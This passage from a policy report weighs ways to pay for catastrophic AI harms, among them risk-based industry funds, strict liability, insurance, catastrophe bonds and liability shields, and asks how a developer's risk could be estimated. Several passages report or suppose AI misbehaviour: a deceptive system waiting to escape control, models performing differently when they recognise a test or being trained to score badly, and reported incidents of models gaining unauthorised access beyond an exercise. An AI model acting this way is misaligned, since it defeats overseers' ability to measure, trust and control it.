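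Large companies could lobby over the risk score, which is a good reason to watch who sets it, but they could lobby over the definition of revenue too. The threat of lobbying is also a poor argument for equal contributions, which are hardest on newcomers. If a developer with revenue of $500 million joined the other three developers, its equal share of the $900 million would be $225 million, or 45% of its revenue. Under a size-based levy, it would pay about $4.5 million.

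### Whether members would watch one another

Members who share the cost of each other's accidents have a reason to make sure the others are careful, whether they divide that cost equally, by size or in some other way. Supporters of equal contributions can cite this advantage, but other ways of sharing the cost have it too. If a fund recalculates its costs as risks change, a developer that pays a share *s* of them saves *s* × *d* × *L* a year by reducing the yearly chance of a loss *L* by *d*. The other members together save the rest, (1 − *s*) × *d* × *L*. Friedman, for example, relies heavily on rivals watching one another but would divide the cost by riskiness.

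A fixed fee gives members much less reason to watch one another. PG&E would have paid the same amount into the wildfire fund even if it had persuaded Edison to remove its unused transmission line. PG&E could gain only by helping to keep the fund from running out.

The way contributions are divided does affect which members have a reason to inspect the others. Suppose inspecting Cedar would cost $40 million a year and reduce the fund's expected losses by $100 million. With equal shares, Alder and Birch would each save $33 million, so neither would pay for the inspection alone, though they could split the cost. If members paid by revenue, Alder would save $60 million and could profitably pay for it alone. But if Alder were the one that needed inspecting, revenue-based shares would save Birch $30 million and Cedar $10 million, together just enough to cover the cost, while equal shares would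 save them $33 million each. Size-based contributions therefore encourage inspection more than equal ones when a small member is dangerous, but less when the largest member is.

AI developers can test any model a rival has released, but not its unreleased models, which companies that guard trade secrets are unlikely to let competitors inspect. Even a member that found a problem would need some way to make its rival fix it.

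With accurate risk-based contributions, the developer that installs the safeguard receives the whole saving of *d* × *L*, so its rivals do not have to persuade it to act. The rivals would still have a reason to report hidden dangers, because when one member's score is too low, the others make up the difference. The fund would need to check these reports carefully, since each member's bill falls when its rivals look more dangerous.

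## The case for paying for AI harms without an industry fund

Some scholars and lawmakers think developers should not share the cost of AI harms at all, whether equally, by size or by risk, or that sharing it matters less than preventing the harm. They would rely on lawsuits, compulsory insurance, regulation, government money or legal protection for companies that follow safety practices. Under each approach, somebody still bears the losses that the responsible developer cannot pay, and most of the approaches still put a price on risk in another form.

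| Approach | Who bears losses above the developer's assets | Where a price on risk appears |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Victims | Damages set by courts |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, up to the policy limit | The premium |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, up to the sum they put in | The interest the developer pays |
| Regulation in advance | Victims or taxpayers | Nowhere |
| Federal backstop | An industry pool, then taxpayers | Payments to the pool, if they vary with risk |
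| Legal protection for safety practices | Victims, even if the developer could pay | Cheaper insurance for certified systems, if insurers offer it |

### Making the responsible developer pay

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Weil argues that frontier developers should face strict liability, the no-fault rule that already covers people who keep tigers or blast with dynamite. Weil thinks negligence law is too narrow. After a car crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Similarly, a court might ask whether a developer ran the usual safety tests, but not whether the developer should have released a model nobody fully understood.

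Strict liability does not solve the judgment-proof problem, so Weil would also charge developers for near misses. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer severe side effects. The developer can afford to compensate them, but the manipulation is evidence that a similar system could do far more damage, so the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked.

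The size of the addition depends on how common near misses are. In the earlier three-developer example, C owns $8 billion and has a 2% chance each year of causing a $20 billion catastrophe, so it ignores $12 billion of the damage. If C has ten near misses for every catastrophe, a court can correct this by charging $1.2 billion per near miss. C then expects to pay $160 million a year for catastrophes and $240 million for near misses, which equals the full expected damage. It would buy the $150 million safeguard, provided that this halves near misses as well as catastrophes. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, however, the court would have to charge about $99 billion per near miss, which C could not pay.

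Weil acknowledges this limit. He also notes that a deceptive system might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control, leaving no near misses to punish. If warnings turn out to be rare, he would consider having a regulator approve models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drugs.

Courts would need to estimate how likely the avoided catastrophe was and how much damage it would have done. A risk-based fund needs the same estimate, but a court would make it only after something had gone wrong. The punitive damages would also normally go to the people who sued over the near miss. Victims of a later catastrophe could collect only what the developer and its insurers had left.

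In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for states to adopt. It would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, caused more than $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The act would exempt businesses that merely use a model, and developers could not shift the liability to them by contract. A developer that released a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years, including those caused by modified versions.

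The bill contains no insurance requirement and no fund, so victims would go unpaid once the developer ran out of money. The one exception is when a developer builds on another's model. Victims can then claim the full amount from either developer, and the two divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm. The bill also does not adopt Weil's charge for near misses. An incident that killed five people but could easily have killed a million would usually fall below the bill's thresholds.

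### Whether strict liability makes developers more careful

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that strict liability is worse than negligence when a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything however careful it was, whereas under negligence it can survive by showing that it took reasonable care. In his example, a developer with $5 billion has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of damage and can choose among three safety programmes. The table adds the expected costs, assuming that a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable.

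| Programme | Price | Remaining chance | Developer's expected cost, strict liability | Developer's expected cost, negligence | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $60m | $2,010m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $50m | $1,050m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $200m | $400m |

A developer that considers only its own costs chooses the basic programme under strict liability and the advanced one under negligence. These figures suggest that negligence would not encourage the comprehensive programme, although Ramakrishnan thinks it would. Even if courts demanded that programme, the developer would do better to buy the basic one for $10 million and risk its $5 billion. An exact risk-based charge would make the comprehensive programme the cheapest choice, because the developer would face the costs in the last column.

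Weil replies that negligence law fails when a model does harm that scientists cannot yet predict or prevent, because a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan disagrees. Courts have held that a drug company can be negligent simply for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use, and he thinks a jury could treat releasing a dangerous model the same way. He found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by arguing that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions. His reading of the law is plausible, but courts have not yet tested it on an AI catastrophe.

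Strict liability could also discourage useful releases. Suppose a free model helps criminals break into some networks but helps many more companies find and repair weaknesses. The developer would pay for the break-ins and earn nothing from the repairs. Weil answers that customers will pay higher prices for AI whose benefits exceed its risks. A developer can charge those prices for a paid service, but not for a model that anyone can download for free.

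The idea has nevertheless gained political support. In autumn 2026 several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A House Democrat drafted a bill to make it easier to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source development and might push AI companies into competing with their own customers.

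### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance keeps the responsible developer liable but gives victims a second source of money. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes combining it with strict liability for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, which would let insurers concentrate their limited capacity on a few policies. The law would also cap the developer's liability to keep premiums affordable. A company can't pay more than it has, so if the cap is well above the developer's assets and the law requires insurance, victims can collect more than they could from an uninsured developer with unlimited liability. Trout doubts that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would make developers take more care.

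He also thinks insurance would correct for over-optimism among the leading developers. They may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimates the prize's value. An insurer has less reason to share their optimism because it stands to lose money.

A badly designed insurance requirement could achieve very little. Trout describes one that would make many companies carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI harm. Insurers would compete for customers in the new market, wait to learn the risk from claims, and spend little effort on catastrophes. He therefore prefers his $2 billion requirement, which applies only to leading developers and named catastrophes. One specialised insurer would probably hold all that risk. It could borrow engineers from the developers, and the law could require it to search regularly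 for new threats.

If the developers own this insurer together, as Trout hopes, it is very close to an industry fund and still needs a formula for what each developer pays. But it could revise that formula every year without waiting for a legislature. It could also refuse to cover a developer that ignored its safety conditions. If the law requires cover and no other insurer offers it, refusal would be a much stronger threat than a higher bill.

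The academics Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can tell a careful developer from a careless one, because insurers have struggled to do so in cybersecurity. Trout replies that a government agency would have the same trouble, since nearly all the experts work for the developers. An insurer can also require a precaution without knowing exactly how much risk it removes, as long as an inspector can check it. Many cyber insurers, for example, require customers to confirm each login with a second device.

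### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could provide cover instead of insurers. Reti and Weil propose this in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), borrowing a method that insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes.

1. The developer sets up a separate company to issue a bond.
2. Investors buy the bond, and the separate company keeps their money in safe assets.
3. The developer pays the investors regular interest, called the coupon.
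4. If a catastrophe defined in the contract occurs, the separate company uses some or all of the money to pay claims, and the investors lose it.
5. If no such catastrophe occurs before the bond expires, the investors get their money back.

The coupon would have a base rate and a surcharge. An independent index would score each developer's safety practices, and developers with lower scores would have higher surcharges. A risk-based fund would use a similar risk score, so both approaches have the same problem of measuring safety.

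Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year. Investors would want that 2% back, plus four to six times that amount for taking on a poorly understood risk, so the coupon would be 10% to 14% a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the total of $50 million would pay for roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

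The contract also has to define what counts as a catastrophe. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to more than a set amount of resources, is faster, but the payment may not match the harm people suffer. The contract could also pay when AI losses across the industry pass a threshold, but this weakens each developer's incentive to be careful. Reti and Weil suggest setting the money aside when the measurable event occurs and releasing it when a court awards damages.

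At first, such bonds would do little for victims or safety. Cover of $500 million would pay for 2.5% of a $20 billion catastrophe, and a developer that pays $10 million a year cannot save more than that by improving its score. Even if the market grew to $5 billion and investors charged 14%, five developers would pay an average of $140 million each, which is less than the cost of C's safeguard.

Reti and Weil reply that regulators could require developers to buy more cover, and that the bonds would produce information. To attract investors, developers would have to publish measures of risk and admit outside auditors. If nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the danger might be greater than developers or regulators assumed. Or investors might not understand the product, or might already own too many technology shares. An AI catastrophe would probably reduce the value of those shares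 just as the bond failed, although investors could protect themselves by betting against technology companies.

### Regulation before the harm

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability, but he thinks neither is enough because both can discourage developers from investigating their own risks. If a developer tests for a danger and finds it, future plaintiffs can use the results to show that the model caused the harm and that the company knew about the danger, which may expose it to punitive damages. Other manufacturers also have a reason to avoid such tests, but the problem is worse in AI because society relies on developers to discover most of the risks.

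Requiring victims to prove causation can reward a developer for releasing a model in a riskier way. If a criminal attacks a power grid using a model that runs on the developer's servers, the developer's records may show this, but if the criminal downloaded the model, the victims may never be able to prove which one the criminal used.

A developer facing ruin may also become more reckless. Suppose a company learns that it has caused more damage than it can pay for, but the trial is two years away. It could rush out a more powerful model in the hope of earning enough to survive, since it would be no worse off if the gamble failed.

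Ramakrishnan considers changes to liability law that might reduce developers' incentive to avoid learning about their risks. Courts could award extra damages against a developer that harmed someone if it had not looked for the danger or hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable if their company had not used a precaution that a similar developer used. He doubts that such changes could fully remove the incentive. He concludes that the law should require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and should give independent experts or officials the power to check. In 2024 he thought detailed regulation might be premature, but he changed his mind as dangerous capabilities emerged.

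Weil objects that regulators do not know which rules would make advanced AI safe, since even the developers do not. This is a serious problem for a rule that prescribes a particular safety technique, but less so for a duty to test, because a regulator can demand an investigation without knowing the result in advance.

Support for such duties has grown. OpenAI asked Congress in September for mandatory testing, independent assessment and evaluation before deployment (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, 2026). Senators were also discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

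Regulation of this kind does not charge developers for the risk that remains or set aside money for victims, so it complements a fund more than it replaces one. It could make a risk-based fund work better, because developers would have to run the tests that their scores depend on.

### A federal backstop

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a three-layer plan for losses too large for any company to cover. The responsible developer or its insurer would pay first, the industry would pay next through assessments charged after the loss, and the federal government would pay the rest. CSIS takes its illustrative figures from an industry report, which suggested about $500 million for the first layer and a pool in the low tens of billions for the second. If the pool were $30 billion, a $100 billion catastrophe would cost the government $69.5 billion.

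The plan therefore includes an industry fund, but CSIS does not propose a formula for dividing its cost. The formula would greatly affect C's incentive to reduce risk. If C had to pay only the first $500 million for its own catastrophe, its safeguard would save it $5 million a year on those payments, compared with $80 million if it were liable up to the value of everything it owned. Only assessments that varied with risk could make up most of the difference.

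CSIS would have Congress define in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe and who certifies one. The drug company Merck went to court over whether an exclusion for acts of war let its insurers refuse about $1.4 billion in claims from the NotPetya cyberattack, and settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack. CSIS would also delay the backstop until the government had collected enough data on AI incidents to design it.

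The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think people exaggerate the difficulty of insuring AI. They expect a private market to develop, as it did for cyber risks. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop will never pay out and will cost nothing. But a guarantee can create moral hazard even if it never pays out, and lenders may charge a developer less because of the guarantee. A fee based on risk, as in Trout's government indemnity, would reduce this problem.

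### Protection from lawsuits in exchange for safety practices

Some proposals would reduce developers' liability. The best known is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444). It covers disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion of property damage. To be covered, the disaster must have happened because someone used a frontier model to make or use a weapon of mass destruction, or because the model itself did something that would be a crime for a human. The developer would not be liable if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, had followed the protocol before release, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

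A merely careless developer could therefore escape liability by following a protocol it wrote itself. If its model helped a terrorist kill 10,000 people, the victims might get nothing from the developer, even if it had $100 billion in the bank. For harms the shield covers, adding another safeguard wouldn't reduce the damages a developer pays, just as it wouldn't reduce a fund member's fixed fee.

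OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026. Its spokesperson said such approaches focus on reducing serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, 2026). Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Fortune, 2026).

SB 3444 never left committee, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026)). Illinois instead passed SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6. It requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risk and undergo yearly independent audits (ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026)). Legislators amended SB 315 to make clear that it creates no civil liability (WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*),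 but it does not contain SB 3444's shield.

In 2025, Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, proposed that private bodies licensed by the government certify developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. This exchange would be stricter than the one in SB 3444 because an outsider would check the safety practices that the bill largely left to the developer.

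CSIS supports a similar model and describes two state versions. Connecticut enacted a pilot in June 2026 that will license up to five verifiers from July 2027. Certification will count as evidence in a developer's favour but will not block a lawsuit. An Ohio bill, still in committee in August, would protect developers much more. A court would presume that a certified developer was not liable for the kind of harm the verifier had checked for. To overcome that presumption, victims would need clear and convincing evidence that the developer had engaged in intentional misconduct, lied to the verifier or hidden a serious risk.

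Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks that issued risky securities could shop among credit rating agencies for a favourable rating, and developers might shop for verifiers in the same way. CSIS replies that the state would license the verifiers and ban their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Its defence should be read with some caution, because the CSIS paper was sponsored by Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this model. The share ban would still leave a conflict of interest, since a strict verifier could lose customers to a lenient one. It would address this conflict more directly if the state assigned verifiers to developers.

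Certification might still help insurers price risk. CSIS suggests that California's insurance commissioner could encourage insurers to charge less for certified systems. Developers would then have a financial reason to get certified, but little reason to become safer afterward unless the verifier graded companies instead of just passing or failing them.

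## Can a developer's risk be estimated well enough to set its bill?

To base contributions on risk, a fund has to estimate how likely each developer is to cause a catastrophe and how much damage that catastrophe would do. No frontier developer has yet caused a catastrophe large enough for a fund to cover, so the estimate has to come from indirect evidence, such as what a model can do in tests or how often its filters fail.

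In the earlier three-developer example, C will buy its $150 million safeguard only if the fund credits more than three-quarters of the true reduction in risk. The safeguard cuts C's yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, so the fund must estimate the new chance at less than 1.25%. Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would not help the fund tell the two risks apart, because a developer with a 2% yearly chance has an 82% chance of avoiding one for ten years, and a developer with a 1% yearly chance has a 90% chance.

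The three-quarters rule also assumes that the fund collects less when its members become safer. Suppose it needs $600 million a year however safe they are, and splits that among its members in proportion to their risk. C pays $400 million without the safeguard. With it, C pays $300 million, because it still accounts for half of the remaining risk. The safeguard saves C only $100 million, so C will not buy it, even if the fund's estimates are perfect.

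### Seven kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it measures | Who can check it | How a developer could improve its score without becoming safer | How soon it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Roughly, what a model may be able to do | Auditors, chip suppliers and cloud companies | Train a small model to imitate a large one | Within a year or so, as training becomes more efficient |
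| Revenue and reach | How much people use the models | Financial auditors | Give models away, or count a large business as one user | Within months for a fast-growing company |
| Dangerous-capability tests | What a model can do when it tries | Outside testers with access to the model | Test half-heartedly, or train the model to do badly | With each new model |
| Quality of safeguards | How often filters and monitoring stop misuse | Outsiders who try to break them, and inspectors with access to internal records | Block known attacks only, or leave some users outside the filters | With each new method of attack |
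| Security of model weights | How hard it would be to steal a model | Security inspectors inside the company | Pass a checklist and neglect whatever it omits | Within days, if somebody opens a new route in |
| Incident history | The failures that somebody noticed | Outsiders, if they can search the logs | Look less hard | When the developer replaces the model involved |
| Expert forecasts | Informed opinion about all of the above | Nobody, for rare events | Influence the experts | With each surprise |

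Computing power and reach are the easiest to check, and European law already uses both. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the EU's AI Act presumes a model to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act also presumes a large effect on the market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. These rules work reasonably well for deciding which models need extra scrutiny. But a fund meant to reward care, and not just charge for size, has to use evidence that is harder to check.

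### From test scores to real danger

Capability tests measure, for example, whether a model can break into a network or carry out a research project by itself. The best models now pass so many of these tests that the results have become hard to interpret, because two models that pass every test get the same score even if one is far more capable. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Anthropic had the same trouble with its best tests of whether AI can automate research, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

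A low score is also hard to interpret, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limitations of its own assessment. Similarly, Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on tests of good behaviour. If contributions depended on these scores, developers would have another reason to train for the tests.

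Trout and colleagues are more hopeful about insurance for businesses that use AI agents. They suggest that insurers set prices using test scores in place of the missing loss records. This seems reasonable for everyday mistakes, because an insurer can run a customer-service agent through thousands of imaginary complaints and count the wrong refunds. Nobody can count catastrophes this way, so the fund's administrators would have to work out how a test score relates to the risk of a real one.

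*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured part of that relationship. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They chose 77 at random to use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial measured the models' usefulness and not the quality of their safeguards.

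Models had already outperformed experts on written biology tests, but they made little difference in the laboratory. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI users did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the others) and generally got further through each procedure. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

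A fund that had relied on the written tests would probably have overestimated the danger from novices. But the trial was too small to give a reliable estimate instead. For the three core tasks, the results are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 640 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%, and more than 3,000 to have the same chance of detecting a 1.4-fold increase.

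The result is also old. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, or increases eightfold in a year. AI's help with laboratory work may not improve at the same rate, but there are signs that it has improved. In October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which measure how much AI helps people with such work (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

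### Safeguards, security and past incidents

A fund could test C's filters by paying outsiders to attack them. These tests would show how well the filters work where C has switched them on, but not whether C has switched them on everywhere. In August Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* appears to describe the same gap. Testers who attacked only the public product would have missed this gap. To find such gaps, a fund would need access to a developer's internal records as well as its models.

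Safeguards also protect the public only while the model's weights are secure, because a thief could run the model without those safeguards. The Next Web reports that an access path to several Anthropic models stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without classifiers to block biological misuse. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights. An annual security inspection could easily miss a lapse that lasts a few weeks.

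The number of known incidents depends on how hard a developer searches, so incident history is a less objective measure of risk than it looks. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering material to show METR, an outside reviewer, it found records that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth case. It then screened about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). If a fund charged the same amount for each incident, the fourth case would have raised Anthropic's bill by a third, even though the company found it because it was preparing for an outside review.

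A fund would also have to decide who was responsible. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside company, which had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Claude had been told it was in a simulation. The fund might blame the testing company for the connection, the developer for the model's behaviour, or both.

Incidents found by a government are harder for a developer to hide. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access and without its usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. A fund could not reliably tell from so few runs whether a safeguard had halved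 the rate, as C's does.

Counting incidents also treats minor and serious ones alike. METR (2026) instead grades incidents by how far an AI agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and how deceptive it was. A fund could give more weight to the worst cases, but there would be fewer of them to count.

### How much outside reviewers can see

Anthropic has published more about its risks than a fund could expect from a reluctant member, but it describes them in words rather than probabilities. In its August report, it argues that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities. It calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment, in which a model consistently pursues goals its developer did not intend, "very unlikely". The expected annual loss from a $20 billion catastrophe is $20 million if "very unlikely" means 0.1% a year, and $1 billion if it means 5%.

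The report raised Anthropic's overall rating for this danger from "very low" to "low". The Next Web explains that Anthropic did so because it was less certain, though it still thought its arguments probably supported the lower rating. Charging developers more when the evidence is uncertain would give them a reason to produce better evidence, but a developer that admits its doubts would then pay more than an equally risky one that keeps quiet.

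Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A contribution based on their judgement would depend mostly on what the models could do, and C would get little credit for its safeguard.

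Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. For its September evaluation of a new model, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) also relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR ran a few tests of its own over ten business days, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

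Outside review can still catch errors. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic based the claim partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the claim on this evidence alone, but it agreed because other evidence, including its own tests, supported the claim.

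By the autumn METR had much wider access to Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers' work. That is a reasonable concern, but in a compensation fund those developers would be the other members. They would have to accept bills based on evidence they could not see, or trust an assessor who could see it.

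A fund also has to compare developers with one another. The closest precedent is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It covered only the danger from misaligned AI agents working inside the companies, so a fund would need similar assessments for misuse and for accidents among customers.

### Asking experts with the Bayesian Truth Serum

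Experts can weigh evidence that no single test captures, but they may not think hard or answer honestly. For his government indemnity scheme, Trout proposes the Bayesian Truth Serum, a survey method that the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than respondents predicted. Its score is

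ln(share who gave the answer ÷ average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. Prelec's method also rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose 100 experts inspect C and say whether its yearly chance of a catastrophe is nearer 1% or 2%. If C's safeguards are weak, 60 of the experts will find a serious flaw. If the safeguards are strong, 20 will. The experts know these rates and at first consider the two cases equally likely. An expert who finds a flaw puts the chance of weak safeguards at 75% and predicts that 50 experts will have found one. An expert who finds no flaw puts the chance at one-third and predicts that about 33 will have found one.

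If the safeguards are weak and everybody answers honestly, 60% of the experts answer "2%". On average they predicted that 42.5% would, so this answer scores ln(0.60 ÷ 0.425), or about 0.34. The answer "1%" is less common than they predicted and scores −0.34. If the safeguards are strong, "2%" scores −0.59 and "1%" scores 0.24. The experts do not know which case they are in, so each must weigh both. Their expected scores are as follows.

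| | Answers "2%" | Answers "1%" |
|---|---|---|
| Expert who found a flaw | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| Expert who found no flaw | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Both kinds of expert do best by answering honestly if they expect the others to do the same. The method works because people who have seen evidence of a danger expect more of their colleagues to have seen it too. It also lets developers say how risky they think a model is without revealing the secrets behind that opinion.

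If ten experts responded instead of 100, a single answer would change the result by ten percentage points. Scores would then depend heavily on luck, and a few friends could manipulate them. Trout wants the vast majority of respondents to be independent experts with no conflict of interest. That may be hard to arrange, since nearly all the experts work for the developers.

The method also rewards honest answers without checking whether they are true. If all the experts overlook the same danger, they can answer honestly and still set C's fee far too low. They might not discover the mistake for decades, whereas a weather forecaster learns of a wrong forecast the next day.

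Of all the respondents, developers know the most and have the strongest reason to lie. If an agency averaged the 100 answers, C could cut its fee by $2 million a year by answering "1%" instead of "2%", which would lower its estimated chance by 0.01 percentage points. If C knew about a flaw, the lie would lower its expected score by about 0.30 points, so the agency would have to pay about $6.6 million per point to make honesty worthwhile. Paying every respondent at that rate would cost about $48 million a year on average, even if those with negative scores had to pay the agency.

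Trout's simpler solution is to ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. If the fund divides a fixed total among developers, C could still lower its own bill by exaggerating the risks of A and B. Trout sees some benefit in this rivalry, because developers would find it harder to agree to understate everyone's risk.

He would also fine developers that colluded, reward whistleblowers, and stop participants from polling experts shortly before the survey, because each prediction has to come from the participant's own knowledge. He writes that existing studies of the method fit the theory but that "more tests are needed". A sensible first trial would use questions that will be answered within months, such as whether outsiders will break a new filter.

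### Building an estimate from its parts

Insurers that have too few past losses to learn from sometimes build a causal model instead. They break a disaster into steps, estimate the chance of each and multiply. For C, an invented model might assume that ten groups a year try to use its AI to make a biological weapon, that its filters fail to stop 20% of them, that the AI's help is enough for 5% of those, and that 20% of the remaining groups carry out an attack. The yearly chance is then about

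10 × 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2%.

A safeguard that halves the filters' failure rate would reduce the result to 1%. In this model, that failure rate is therefore the measurement that matters for C's bill. The fund can test the filters directly, but it can only guess how many groups will try.

Multiplying the four numbers compounds their errors. If each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, the result could typically be wrong by a factor of about four. C's chance might then be anywhere from 0.5% to 8%. The low end equals the chance for A and B, so the fund could not be sure that C was riskier. The hardest step to estimate may be the third, which is close to what Hong and colleagues tried to measure with 153 people.

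Models of AI catastrophes are still at an early stage. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues called on insurers, risk modellers and governments to develop formal catastrophe scenarios and to study how one failure could cause losses at many businesses. Even California's wildfire modellers, who had many past fires to work from, had little data on what utilities had paid.

In his 2025 article, Trout finds that insurers have priced other rare disasters fairly well when they knew about the danger, even if its probability was uncertain, as with nuclear accidents and pandemic deaths covered by life insurance. They suffered ruinous losses from dangers they had not considered, including the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the long business closures of the coronavirus pandemic. A fund's worst mistake might likewise be to leave out a whole type of disaster, so the regular search for new threats that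 Trout recommends could be more useful than refining the estimates for familiar ones.

### Predicting losses, ranking developers and using tiers

To charge each developer its expected loss, a fund needs absolute estimates in dollars. Suppose it underestimates every developer's chance of a catastrophe by a factor of ten. It would still divide a given bill correctly, because C would still account for two-thirds of the risk. But it would estimate that the safeguard reduces C's expected loss from $40 million to $20 million. If it charged C these amounts, C would save only $20 million by buying the safeguard, so it would not spend $150 million on it.

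Ranking developers from safest to riskiest is easier, because many of the unknowns affect them all. If the fund overestimates how many groups want to build a weapon, that may raise every developer's estimate by the same proportion and leave the order unchanged. But a charge based only on rank can give a developer no reason to reduce its risk. If C's chance fell from 2% to 1%, C would still be the riskiest of the three and would pay the same.

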